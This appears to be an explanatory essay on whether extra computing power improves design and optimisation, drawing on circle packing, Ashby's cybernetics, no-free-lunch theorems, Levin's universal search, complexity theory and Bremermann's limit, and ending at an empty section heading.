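# Whether more computing power yields better design and optimisation

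## What the question asks

Design and optimisation both involve searching a huge set of possibilities for a good one. An engineer does this when shaping a turbine blade, as does a mathematician looking for a dense arrangement of spheres. Since the mid-twentieth century, people have given more and more of this work to computers, which have become enormously faster. Computing power, or compute, is the number of elementary operations, such as additions and comparisons, available for a task. It is hard to establish whether more compute by itself yields better designs, because much else improved while computers got faster.

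The question becomes manageable as a comparison. If the statement of a design problem and the method of searching for solutions stay the same, but the search can use ten times as many operations, how much better is the best design it finds?

### Twenty-six circles in a square

A standard test for automated discovery systems is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may have any sizes and may touch, but they may not overlap. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) states the puzzle formally. Each circle has a centre (x, y) and a radius r greater than zero. Both x and y must lie between r and 1 − r, which keeps the circle inside the square. The distance between any two centres must be at least the sum of the two radii, which prevents overlap.

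A candidate is one possible design, here a list of 78 numbers (52 coordinates and 26 radii). The search space is the set of all candidates a procedure can consider. The objective is the quantity used to rank candidates, here the sum of the radii. A checker tests whether a candidate meets the requirements. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) prints a checker taken from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system. The checker's few lines of code test whether any of the 325 pairs of circles overlap and whether any circle crosses one of the four walls. An evaluation is the scoring of one candidate. The specification consists of the search space, objective, constraints and checker, and the search procedure is the rule for choosing which candidate to try next.

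An evaluation here takes a tiny fraction of a second, the checker is exact, and nobody disputes the objective. Few real design problems have all these advantages, and designing a new drug has none of them.

The puzzle also has an upper limit that is easy to derive. The total area of the circles is π times the sum of their squared radii, and it cannot exceed 1, the area of the square. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums, the square of a sum of 26 numbers is at most 26 times the sum of their squares. The sum of the radii is therefore at most √(26/π), or about 2.877. *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (2026) gives a proof that lowers this limit to roughly 2.717. The best packing on record has a sum of about 2.636, so if the proof is correct, no computer can beat that record by more than about 3 per cent.

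"How much better" therefore needs a yardstick. A simple packing puts 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and squeezes a twenty-sixth into the gap between four of them. The small circle has radius 0.1 × (√2 − 1), about 0.041, so the radii add up to 2.541. Going from there to the record raises the score by less than 4 per cent, but that is more than half of the improvement the 2.717 ceiling allows. Both figures are correct, so an author can make extra compute look weak or powerful by choosing which one to report.

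### Four ways to a better packing

The simplest way to improve a packing is to run more evaluations. Suppose a procedure starts each attempt from a fresh random layout, and one attempt in a hundred reaches the record. The chance of reaching the record at least once is then about 10 per cent with ten attempts, 63 per cent with a hundred, and almost 100 per cent with a thousand. Each extra attempt adds less to the chance of success than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. But when the number of attempts is repeatedly multiplied by ten, the gains first grow and then shrink almost to nothing. Even in this simple case, the benefit of ten times more computing depends on how many attempts have already been made.

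A better search procedure can replace many evaluations. When packing 26 circles, once the centres are fixed, every constraint on the radii is a linear inequality, and a standard technique, linear programming, finds the best radii exactly. A procedure that uses it searches over the 52 coordinates of the centres instead of all 78 numbers. One starting program in *EvoDuet* (2026), a system that combines web search with problem solving, lacked this step. It put 26 points on a six-by-six grid and scaled the radii pair by pair. With ten times the operations, it could have tried more layouts, but it would still have set the radii by a rough rule.

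Widening the search space can bring in designs that no computing budget could previously reach. The record packing is asymmetric, so a procedure confined to symmetric layouts will miss it however long it runs. Gideoni and colleagues narrowed the space instead by forbidding radii above 0.1, and all their search methods then stopped at the same, lower score. (They print that score as 2.514, but two digits are probably swapped, since the grid above obeys the same limit and reaches 2.541.) *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) widens the space further by allowing the container to be a rectangle rather than a square. Every packing of the square is still allowed, and slightly better ones appear in rectangles that are almost square, though these are improvements only if the container doesn't have to be square.

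If the real purpose is to stamp discs out of sheet metal with as little waste as possible, the sum of the radii is a poor proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that objective. A single circle of radius 0.5 covers about 79 per cent of the square, exactly the same share as twenty-five circles of radius 0.1, but the sum of the radii is 0.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, an online table of records, lists the covered area and the sum of radii in separate columns. A manufacturer who wants to reduce waste gains more from changing the objective, which takes no computation, than from using a faster computer to maximise the wrong sum.

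### Ashby's account of selection

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave this way of thinking a general form in his 1956 essay "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. He began by observing that answers are easy to produce. An equation of 13 symbols, each from an alphabet of 50, takes about 73 binary digits to write down. He calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, turning left or right as they collide, spell out any such equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might also write a true equation, but would have no tendency to leave out the false ones. Ashby concluded that solving a problem is a matter of appropriate selection, and that intelligence is, for practical purposes, the power to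 select.

Selection can be measured in bits, and picking one of N equally likely options is a selection of log₂ N bits. Choosing between two plumbers is a one-bit selection. If a secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, that is a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby used this example to answer an old objection, that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select and so can never outdo the designer. The designer need only select a selector, which can then make a far larger selection, just as a gardener who picks a sieve thereby sorts thousands of stones from the soil.

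This shows that amplification is possible, but not how long the second stage takes. In his essay, Ashby calculates the search time for a design with a thousand components, each of which can take a hundred forms. If only complete combinations can be tested, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ of them, and at one test a second the search takes roughly 10¹⁹⁹² years. A machine a trillion times faster needs roughly 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years, which Ashby rightly regarded as practically no change. If each component can be judged separately, 100,000 tests are enough, and the slow machine finishes in a little over a day. Ten times the computing power would cut this second search to less than three hours, but it is useless for the first. The difference depends entirely on the structure of the problem and whether the search procedure exploits it.

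Ashby also compared problem solving with receiving a message. One party goes through the options while another, who can recognise what is wanted, answers "reject" or "accept". The quickest scheme divides the remaining options in half with each question. Even 10²⁰⁰⁰ options then need only about 6,644 answers, which would take less than two hours at one a second. But this works only if something can answer such questions. Ashby returned to this point in the abstract of *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961), writing that selection better than chance comes "only as a consequence of information received and processed".

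More operations help process information but do not automatically supply more of it. In circle packing, a program can check and score each candidate with very little computation, so extra operations readily produce more results. When evaluating a candidate requires a flight test or a clinical trial, a faster processor may simply have to wait for the result. A good model can supply some of the missing information. Ashby's example was Neptune, which Le Verrier and Adams located in months with pencil and paper, when sweeping the sky with a telescope might have taken a lifetime. The model worked because it already contained a great deal of knowledge about gravity.

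Prior knowledge, meaning the assumptions built into a search before its first evaluation, is the other large source of information. In a small example of Ashby's, a searcher who moves at random needs about 3.6 trials on average to find an acceptable state, while one who knows the pattern of acceptable states needs about 2.4. In the circle-packing problem, a program in *Escher-Loop* (2026) starts from staggered rows of 5, 5, 6, 5 and 5, an arrangement that someone's judgement or an earlier search had suggested was promising. *EvoDuet* includes a web query for the coordinates of a packing that scores about 2.635977, so that the next program can use them directly. If such a query succeeds, it replaces the search, and the resulting score is not due to compute.

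Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence* identifies a gap in Ashby's account. It defines intelligence as including both drawing appropriate distinctions and choosing among the things distinguished, and Ashby dealt mostly with the choosing. The criticism seems right. The air molecules spell out equations only after someone has fixed an alphabet and a code, and we can count bits only once we have a set of possibilities. Deciding what belongs in the search space is part of design, and often a hard part.

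### Training and running

In systems that learn, the operations and the search procedure are not fully separable, and this is the main complication in the tenfold comparison. A language model, for example, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. During training, the computer works through many examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. Running the model, also called inference, uses the parameters as they stand to produce an output. Developers usually train a model before a particular problem arises, and users then run it on that problem. Training compute therefore builds the search procedure, the sieve in Ashby's gardener example, and running compute applies it.

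A model with more training may propose good packings in its first few attempts because the training compute has improved its search procedure. Counting only the attempts leaves out that compute and makes the search look more efficient than it is. How much training adds per problem depends on how many problems the model is used for. If training takes a million units of compute and each problem takes one, training accounts for nearly all the compute used to solve a single problem. Spread over ten million problems, it adds a tenth of a unit to each.

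In their main comparisons on mathematical problems, Gideoni and colleagues gave every method a budget of $20 per problem and used models from a single family, Google's Gemini 2.5. These experiments can compare ways of using compute to run trained models, but they cannot show what ten times more training would have done, because every method relied on models that Google had already trained.

In some systems, the search procedure itself changes as the number of operations grows. *Helix* (2026) describes an evolutionary reinforcement-learning system whose tasks include the 26 circles. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters according to the scores its outputs receive. When this happens during a search, a single evaluation both scores a candidate and changes the procedure that proposes the next one.

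The question of how much ten times more computing power would help has a narrow version and a broad one. In the narrow version, a trained model stays fixed and gets ten times as much compute to run. In the broad version, only the learning method and the training data stay fixed, and the developer can divide ten times the total compute between training and running the model. The broad version should yield at least as large a gain if the developer divides the compute well, because the developer could still use the whole increase to run the model. In practice, larger training runs often also use more data, which the broad version holds fixed.

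### The kinds of evidence

A conclusive test would take many real design problems, hold everything constant except the number of computing operations, and compare the results when that number differs by a factor of thousands. This would be prohibitively expensive, and it can no longer be done for the past because methods changed along with machines. The available evidence is partial. Mathematical proofs hold for every computer, but the classes of problems they cover may not resemble those engineers face. Running old software on new hardware, and new software on old hardware, separates the effects of the two, but it is practical for only a few problems.

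Statistics from decades of technical progress cover a larger scale than those swaps. They include the record behind the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit growing compute eventually beat hand-built knowledge. But over those decades data and research effort also grew, and algorithms improved. Experiments with a fixed budget are better controlled, but they are usually small and use problems with a ready-made checker. Studies of imperfect goals test whether a higher score still means a better design. Reports from working design systems concern products that people use, but they seldom include a matching run with less compute. Arguments that intelligence is a general advantage go furthest beyond what has been measured, and they depend on how much of the world resembles a problem in which every candidate gets an instant and correct score.

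## What search theory proves

### Blind sampling

The simplest search procedure draws candidates at random, scores each one and keeps the best. It does not use earlier scores to choose later candidates, so any improvement comes only from making more evaluations. That makes it a useful baseline for judging more sophisticated procedures.

Suppose a fraction q of the search space is good enough. One random draw misses that fraction with probability 1 − q, and N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

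1 − (1 − q)^N

Each packing attempt had a one-in-a-hundred chance of reaching the record, so q = 0.01. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit, the chance that all N draws miss, (1 − q)^N, has to fall to 0.05. When q is small, (1 − q)^N is close to e^(−qN), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so N must be about 3/q. A designer therefore needs roughly 300 draws to find a design in the best 1 per cent, and about three million to find one in the best millionth.

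The size of the search space does not appear in this formula, so three hundred draws will probably include one from the top 1 per cent, whether there are a million candidates or Ashby's 10²⁰⁰⁰. But a candidate in the top 1 per cent may still be no good. If only one of Ashby's combinations works, nearly everything in the top 1 per cent is a failure.

Sampling controls the rank of the best candidate found, but the score of a candidate at that rank depends on how scores are distributed. Wolpert and Macready remark in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that scores in many practical problems roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. For that case, the table gives the expected best score in standard deviations above the average.

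| Random draws | Expected best score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 0.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.48 |

For large N, the expected best of N draws grows very slowly, roughly like √(2 ln N). The expected best of a hundred draws is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and doubling that to 5.02 takes about two million draws. If random turbine designs differed in efficiency with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, going from a hundred draws to a million would add 4.7 points but require ten thousand times as many draws.

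The gain from more draws depends on how scores are distributed. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best of N draws is N/(N + 1), which is already 0.99 after 99 draws, so further computing can add almost nothing. If scores have a heavy tail, so that the share of candidates scoring above s falls as 1/s², each tenfold increase in draws multiplies the expected best by about 3.2, with no upper limit. A designer who does not know the shape of the upper tail cannot use the formula to predict the gain from more sampling.

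### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready proved that, averaged over all possible problems, a search procedure that learns from its scores does no better than one that ignores them.

Their setting is a finite search space X and a finite set Y of possible scores. An objective f assigns one score to each candidate. A search procedure is any rule that takes the candidates evaluated so far, together with their scores, and chooses a new one. Let d be the list of scores, in order, after m evaluations. For any two procedures a₁ and a₂, and for any list d,

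Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that procedure a, run on objective f for m evaluations, produces the list d. The sum runs over every possible objective. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores obtained, such as the best score so far, therefore has the same average for both procedures.

A case with three candidates, A, B and C, is small enough to check by hand. If each scores either 0 or 1, there are eight possible objectives. The first procedure always evaluates A, B and C in that order. The second adapts, starting with C and then evaluating A next if C scored 1 or B next if C scored 0. The table lists the best score so far after one, two and three evaluations.

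| Scores of A, B, C | Fixed order | Adaptive order |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 |

The procedures differ on individual rows but have the same average, as would any other order, because a score already obtained carries no information about the others. Among the four objectives in which C scores 0, two have a 1 at A and two have a 1 at B, so neither point is a better choice to try next. Wolpert and Macready point out that, by the same argument, a procedure that always climbs towards higher scores finds the maximum no faster, on average, than one that always descends.

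The averages in the bottom row rise with every evaluation, so search is not futile, though people sometimes read the theorem that way. The theorem rules out any advantage from choosing the next candidate cleverly, however much calculation goes into the choice, because the definition of a procedure sets no limit on that calculation. A machine that performs a trillion operations before every evaluation performs the same on average as one that picks blindly without repeats. Under the theorem's assumptions, then, ten times the compute helps only if it allows more evaluations, and those help only as much as they would in blind sampling without repeats. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that if n of the |X| candidates are optimal, any procedure that never repeats itself takes an average of (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations to find the first of them.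 With a million candidates and a single best one, that is about half a million evaluations.

In their theorem, Wolpert and Macready count distinct evaluations and ignore running time. They exclude branch and bound, a technique that judges partial solutions and discards whole families of candidates at once. Ashby's component-by-component search falls outside the theorem for the same reason. The use of linear programming to set the radii in circle packing also falls outside it because, like much of engineering optimisation, it relies on a known formula for the constraints and not just on scores.

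Under the theorem, two search procedures with the same average performance can still carry different risks. Wolpert and Macready show that one procedure may beat another by a wide margin on a few objectives and lose narrowly on many. A designer who mainly wants to avoid disasters could still have reason to prefer one of them.

### When the tie breaks

The original theorem averages over every conceivable objective, but a tie can also occur within a smaller set. Igel and Toussaint set out the exact condition. The set must be closed under permutation, meaning that whenever it contains an objective, it also contains every objective obtained by shuffling the same scores among the candidates. Each objective in the set must also be equally likely.

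The three-candidate example shows what happens when the condition fails. If the set contains every objective in which exactly one candidate scores 1, shuffling the scores only changes which candidate wins. The set is therefore closed, and every procedure needs two evaluations on average to find the winner. If the designer knows that B never wins, the remaining set is not closed. A procedure that tries A and then C now needs 1.5 evaluations on average, while one that starts with B needs 2.5. The designer benefits from knowing about B only by using that knowledge to choose a procedure.

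Few sets of objectives are closed under permutation. With three candidates and two possible scores, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed, or about 6 per cent. With four candidates the share falls to 31 in 65,535. Igel and Toussaint recognise that this count settles little, since the closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice. Their better argument is that in most real problems some candidates resemble each other, and similar candidates get similar scores. Moving one circle a tiny distance, for example, changes the best achievable sum of radii only slightly. Shuffling the scores of all layouts at random would put excellent layouts beside terrible ones, so a set of objectives that rules out such jumps cannot be closed under permutation.

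The tie can also disappear when candidates vary continuously. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that on the real numbers such theorems hold only in a few extreme cases. But digital computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so Wolpert and Macready's finite setting still covers anything a program can try.

Breaking the condition guarantees only that some procedure beats another on some measure. The advantage may be tiny, which is why Igel and Toussaint describe a possible "Free Appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

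Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, asked how many problems can suit a given procedure. Let p be the share of candidates that count as a success, which is also the chance that one blind draw succeeds. Let q_min be the success rate per evaluation that the designer wants. Then the share of problems on which the procedure reaches that rate is at most

p / q_min

If one candidate in a billion is acceptable, a given search procedure can achieve a success rate of at least one in a thousand on no more than one problem in a million.

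The proof starts from the fact that the probabilities a procedure assigns to the candidates for its next choice add up to 1, whatever clues it receives. If the acceptable candidates could be anywhere, the procedure's average chance of choosing one is therefore p. Because a probability is never negative, that chance can be q_min or more in at most a share p/q_min of cases. Montañez also expresses the result in bits. A procedure that is 2^b times as likely to succeed as a blind draw has an advantage of b bits, which it can have on at most a share 2^(−b) of problems. A procedure can therefore have a millionfold advantage, about 20 bits, on at most one problem in a million.

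Montañez presents this bound as an answer to critics who object that real problems are not uniformly distributed, since the number of favourable problems stays small whatever the distribution. That is correct, but it does not fully answer the objection, because the problems engineers meet could all come from the favourable millionth, and the bound would then not hinder them.

A second bound of his is more informative about compute. It limits the average success rate per evaluation to

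(I + D + 1) / log₂(1/p)

where I is the number of bits that the available information, such as training data or an objective function, carries about where the successes lie, and D measures how predictable their location was to begin with. Take one acceptable candidate in a billion, so that the denominator is about 30 bits, and suppose that every location is equally likely, so that D is zero. If the data carry 5 bits about the location, no procedure can exceed a success rate of about 20 per cent. A faster computer can extract more of those 5 bits, but it cannot turn them into 10. In circle packing this limit has no force, because the scoring program determines exactly which layouts qualify and the only obstacle is the labour of finding them. In drug design, where the information consists of a limited set of laboratory results, it may be the limit that matters.

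### How much structure real problems have

Wolpert and Macready average over all objectives, and almost all of these are lists of scores with no pattern, which nobody would try to optimise. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it, and a regular object has a short program. Short programs are so much rarer than strings that at most about one string of bits in 500,000 has a program 20 bits shorter than itself.

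Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this objection with experiments in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They studied supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to label new ones, and for which Wolpert had proved a related theorem. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, rearranged each row into a small image, and gave the images to networks designed for photographs. The networks still predicted well, although the images had no spatial structure. They also measured the probabilities that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, assigned to number sequences. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence grew longer, and this bias towards simple sequences was especially strong in larger versions of the model. GPT-2, an earlier model, assigned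 higher probabilities to simple sequences even with random parameters, before any training.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real data share a good deal of structure, and that one flexible learner biased towards simple answers can work in many fields. In their view the theorems "should play no part" in debates about building models. They also calculate that if a program picks the best of 100 million models by their results on 20,000 held-out examples, there is a 99 per cent probability that the chosen model's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. The number of examples needed for a given margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. So, given enough examples, computing power can do some of the method selection that engineers have usually done by judgement.

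A preference for simplicity helps much less in search than in prediction. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) gave every objective a probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit of complexity halves the probability. Some procedures then do better than others, but Everitt and colleagues prove that, under weak assumptions, no computable procedure needs far fewer evaluations on average than random search to find the maximum.

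Needle-in-a-haystack objectives, which score 0 everywhere except at one candidate, show how this can happen. They are very simple, because naming the winner among a billion candidates takes about 30 bits and the rest of the description is short. Each objective therefore has a probability of very roughly 2⁻³⁰, but there are a billion of them, or about 2³⁰, so together they keep a substantial share of the total probability however large the search space becomes. A procedure must examine half the space on average to find the winner in each case. This measure gives no credit for coming close to the maximum, whereas a designer would usually be content with a near miss. Still, the result suggests that engineers benefit less from simplicity as such than from particular kinds of regularity, such as smoothness or parts that they can judge separately.

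Wolpert had already replied to arguments from simplicity before Goldblum and colleagues published theirs. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that the uniform average was a mathematical tool and never a claim about the world. What matters is a formula for performance under any distribution of problems. The probability that a procedure achieves a given result is

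Σ_f P(f) × D(f)

where P(f) is the probability of meeting objective f, and D(f) is the probability that the procedure achieves the result on f. The first factor depends only on the world and the second only on the procedure. A procedure does well when its strengths fall on the problems that actually occur, or in Wolpert's term when the two are "aligned".

Wolpert then extends the theorem to the distributions themselves. Averaged over all possible distributions P(f), all procedures again perform equally well. Showing that the real distribution is uneven is therefore not enough to recommend a procedure, because one has to know how it is uneven. Wolpert considers it circular to prove that simplicity-seeking procedures win by assuming a distribution that favours simplicity. He gives the example of cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-out data.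 Over all possible problems, choosing the method that does worst would succeed just as often. No scientist would do that, but Wolpert observes that nobody has formalised the assumption that justifies the usual practice.

The two sides disagree less than their language implies. Wolpert asks for an assumption about the world, and Goldblum and colleagues offer measurements to support one. Their evidence makes it reasonable to expect that a procedure which has worked on many real problems will work on the next, although no theorem guarantees it. It also shows that any improvement over blind sampling comes from a match between the procedure and the problem, which a faster computer does not change.

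### Levin's universal search

Computing power alone might be enough to find a method that suits the problem. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a procedure that tries every possible method, in an order that wastes surprisingly little time.

The search uses a programming language in which every program is a string of bits and no complete program is the beginning of another. Each program of L bits gets a share 2^(−L) of the computer's time, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time and a 20-bit program about a millionth. Because no complete program is the beginning of another, the shares add up to no more than the whole.

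The search proceeds in rounds. In round k, the computer runs every program of length L up to k bits for 2^(k − L) steps. In round 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Whenever a program produces an output, a checker tests whether it solves the problem, and the search stops if it does. If no output passes, round k + 1 begins, and every program gets twice as many steps as before. These time limits prevent a program that never finishes from blocking the others.

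Suppose that some program of L bits would solve the problem in t steps, including the check. It succeeds at the latest in the first round that gives it t steps. That round takes fewer than 2 × t × 2^L steps, and the earlier rounds together take no more than that, so the whole search needs fewer than 4 × t × 2^L steps. Levin's search therefore takes less than 4 × 2^L times as long as the best program for the job, even though that program is not known in advance. This factor does not grow with the size of the problem, and algorithm theory ignores constant factors, so in that sense the procedure is optimal.

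In practice the constant is prohibitively large. For a 50-bit program, which is only about six characters of ordinary text, it is 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. If that program would solve the problem in one second, Levin's search could take about 36 million years, before allowing for the small factor. A computer a million times faster could still take 36 years. Ten times the computing power lengthens the programs the search can find in a given time by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is less than half a character.

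Useful programs are much longer. Goldblum and colleagues mention that a nearly state-of-the-art program for recognising images fits into 280 characters of code. At seven bits a character, that is 1,960 bits, which gives a factor of around 10⁵⁹⁰. The program would be far longer without PyTorch, a large library of ready-made routines for machine learning. A language with the right building blocks is a form of prior knowledge. Anything that shortens the solution by 50 bits saves as much time as a computer 10¹⁵ times faster.

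Trained models can shorten a search in a similar way. If a language model proposes the right program once in a thousand attempts, finding it takes about a thousand attempts on average, however long the program is. In effect, training has replaced the program's length in bits with a much smaller number, about ten, because ten bits give about a thousand possibilities.

The search also depends on its checker. Without one, the computer would keep producing outputs with no basis for stopping at any of them. When the task is to find the best design rather than any valid one, the designer has to set a target score. In the circle-packing puzzle, a search with a target of 2.63 would eventually stop because that score is achievable. A target of 2.72 is above the proposed ceiling of 2.717, and if that ceiling is correct, the search would run for ever without reporting that the task is impossible.

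### What unlimited compute would buy

Exponential running times and physical limits make such searches impractical. If a computer could perform any number of operations instantly, however, it could go through all of Ashby's 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, provided that it could also run the test for each. With every coordinate and radius rounded to ten decimal places, the circle-packing puzzle has around 10⁷⁸⁰ candidates, and the computer could list them all and pick the best. The choice of search procedure would no longer matter, and neither would any prior knowledge that only saved time.

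The designer would still have to supply the specification, and if its objective is a poor proxy for what the designer wants, a perfect search will maximise the proxy. A computer must also be able to run the checker. Computers can check a mathematical proof, but checking a drug would require an accurate model of the human body, and building one takes facts that biologists have yet to measure.

Calculation cannot replace missing facts when the existing data fit more than one possibility. Wolpert imagines two universes that have produced identical data so far but will differ in later experiments. No analysis of the data can show scientists which one they live in. They could bet on the simpler one, and with unlimited compute they could make that bet very well. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) describes algorithms that perform very well on all structured classification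 problems but are computable only in the limit, so a real computer could approach their answers without ever being sure of having reached them. Even with such algorithms, scientists would need to run a later experiment to find out which universe they live in.

Suppose a laboratory can test one compound a day, and one compound in 10,000 works. If the chemists choose at random, the blind-sampling formula gives about 30,000 tests, or 82 years, for a 95 per cent chance of success. If a computer model narrows the field so that one compound in 100 works, the laboratory needs only about 300 tests, or ten months. Computing power can therefore help a great deal, but only if the model contains enough true information about the chemistry to raise the odds; without that information, the search would take 82 years even with unlimited computing.

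## What complexity theory implies for design

### How running time grows

Computational complexity theory is the study of how the number of operations a problem requires grows with its size, n. The size is the amount of input, such as the number of parts in a machine or cities on a route. Theorists keep only the fastest-growing term of the operation count and drop its multiplier. They call a procedure that takes 5n³ + 40n operations cubic, because for large n nearly all the operations come from the n³ term, and doubling n multiplies that term by eight.

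The table shows how much larger a problem a computer can solve in the same time if it performs ten or a thousand times as many operations.

| Cost | Example | 10 times the compute | 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Reading a list once | 10 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
| n² | Checking every pair of parts for overlap | 3.2 times larger | 32 times larger |
| n³ | Solving n linear equations by elimination | 2.2 times larger | 10 times larger |
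| 2ⁿ | Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices | 3 more choices | 10 more choices |
| n! | Trying every order of n jobs, starting from 20 | No more jobs | 2 more jobs |

With a thousand times the compute, a firm whose computer can now handle 100 parts could handle 100,000 if computing time grows linearly with the number of parts, n. It could handle 1,000 if the time grows as n³, and about 110 if it grows as 2ⁿ. In Ashby's design problem, the time grows linearly when components are judged separately, but as 100ⁿ when complete combinations are tested, so testing combinations with a thousand times the compute allows only one more component.

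Step counts such as n² and n³, where the power is fixed, are polynomial, while 2ⁿ is exponential. An exponential step count always overtakes a polynomial one eventually, but it may be smaller when n is small. At n = 20, 2ⁿ is about 1 million and n⁵ is 3.2 million, and 2ⁿ stays smaller until n reaches 23.

### NP-hard problems

In the travelling salesman problem, a traveller must visit n cities and return home by the shortest route. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different routes. A computer checking a billion routes a second would need about two years to check them all, and about 800 years for 22 cities. Faster exact methods exist, but Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* that all the known ones still take exponential time.

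Checking a proposed answer is much easier than finding one. If someone claims to have a tour shorter than 10,000 kilometres, anyone can add up the distances. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, and P is the class of those it can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, a theorist shows how to rewrite any instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. Most researchers believe that none exists, meaning that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

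Many design problems are NP-hard. Lorkowski, Kosheleva and colleagues (2015) conclude from this, in *How Design Quality Improves with Increasing Computational Abilities*, that a feasible procedure can, in general, produce only a near-optimal design. Kreinovich gives a more specific case in *Expert Knowledge Is Needed for Design under Uncertainty*. An engineer wants some quantity, such as the load on a beam, to stay within set bounds, or to leave them only with a small probability. Finding design parameters that keep such probabilities within given limits is NP-hard in general.

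An NP-hardness proof concerns procedures that find the exact optimum for every possible instance, including instances that nobody would meet in practice. An engineer cannot tell from such a proof how hard one particular bridge is to optimise, or how close to the optimum a fast procedure would come.

### Bremermann's limit

Almost a decade before computer scientists posed the P versus NP question, Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, asked how much searching any physical machine could do. A computer must represent each bit by a physical state, such as an energy level, and measure that state to read it. A machine of mass m has at most mc² of energy available, by Einstein's E = mc². Heisenberg's uncertainty principle implies that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant. The machine does best by dividing its energy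 into portions of size ΔE and using one for each bit, which lets it process at most mc²/h bits per second, or about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ for each gram. Bremermann rounded this up to 2 × 10⁴⁷ and called it a conjecture, since his argument did not cover every complication in the physics.

Under Bremermann's limit, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for ten billion years, could process no more than about 10⁹³ bits. A circuit with 309 binary inputs has 2³⁰⁹ input combinations, which is slightly more than 10⁹³, so that computer could not test them all even at one bit per test. A computer a thousand times heavier could handle only about ten more inputs. Bremermann's own example, choosing the best setting of 300 binary variables, is slightly too small to exceed the limit, because the Earth-mass computer would finish in roughly 50 million years at one bit per setting.

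Bremermann concluded that "sheer data processing quantity" would not solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities, and that people would have to look for "refinements" and "tricks". He still expected faster computers to be a great help.

Bremermann had also tried to avoid listing every combination by improving a design through small changes, as evolution does, but such a search can get stuck. Suppose a design scores 0.5 with neither of two features, 0 with only one, and 1 with both. A procedure that starts with neither, changes one feature at a time and accepts only improvements will never reach the design with both. With n features, it may have to change half of them at once, and the number of ways to do that grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ. Bremermann also tried combining partly improved solutions, as sexual reproduction does, on linear programming problems, for which a standard technique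 already existed. His method worked for four variables but stalled at eight.

The blog post *Transcomputational Problems* argues that Bremermann's limit "is not a limit", because it applies only to a given way of solving a problem. Testing whether a 200-digit number is prime by trying every divisor up to its square root could take about 10¹⁰⁰ divisions, but a laptop using a better method needs less than a second. The post also describes how Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak wrote a program to take a chess knight to every square of the board by trying all possible moves. Before running it, he calculated that it would take about 10²⁵ years.

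Better algorithms cannot make every problem tractable. The same post describes Larry Stockmeyer's proof that any circuit able to decide every formula in a certain class of logical formulas, each short enough to fit into eight lines of text, needs more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. This holds whether or not P equals NP. Even so, a small program might decide every such formula that anyone ever writes down.

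### Naam's argument

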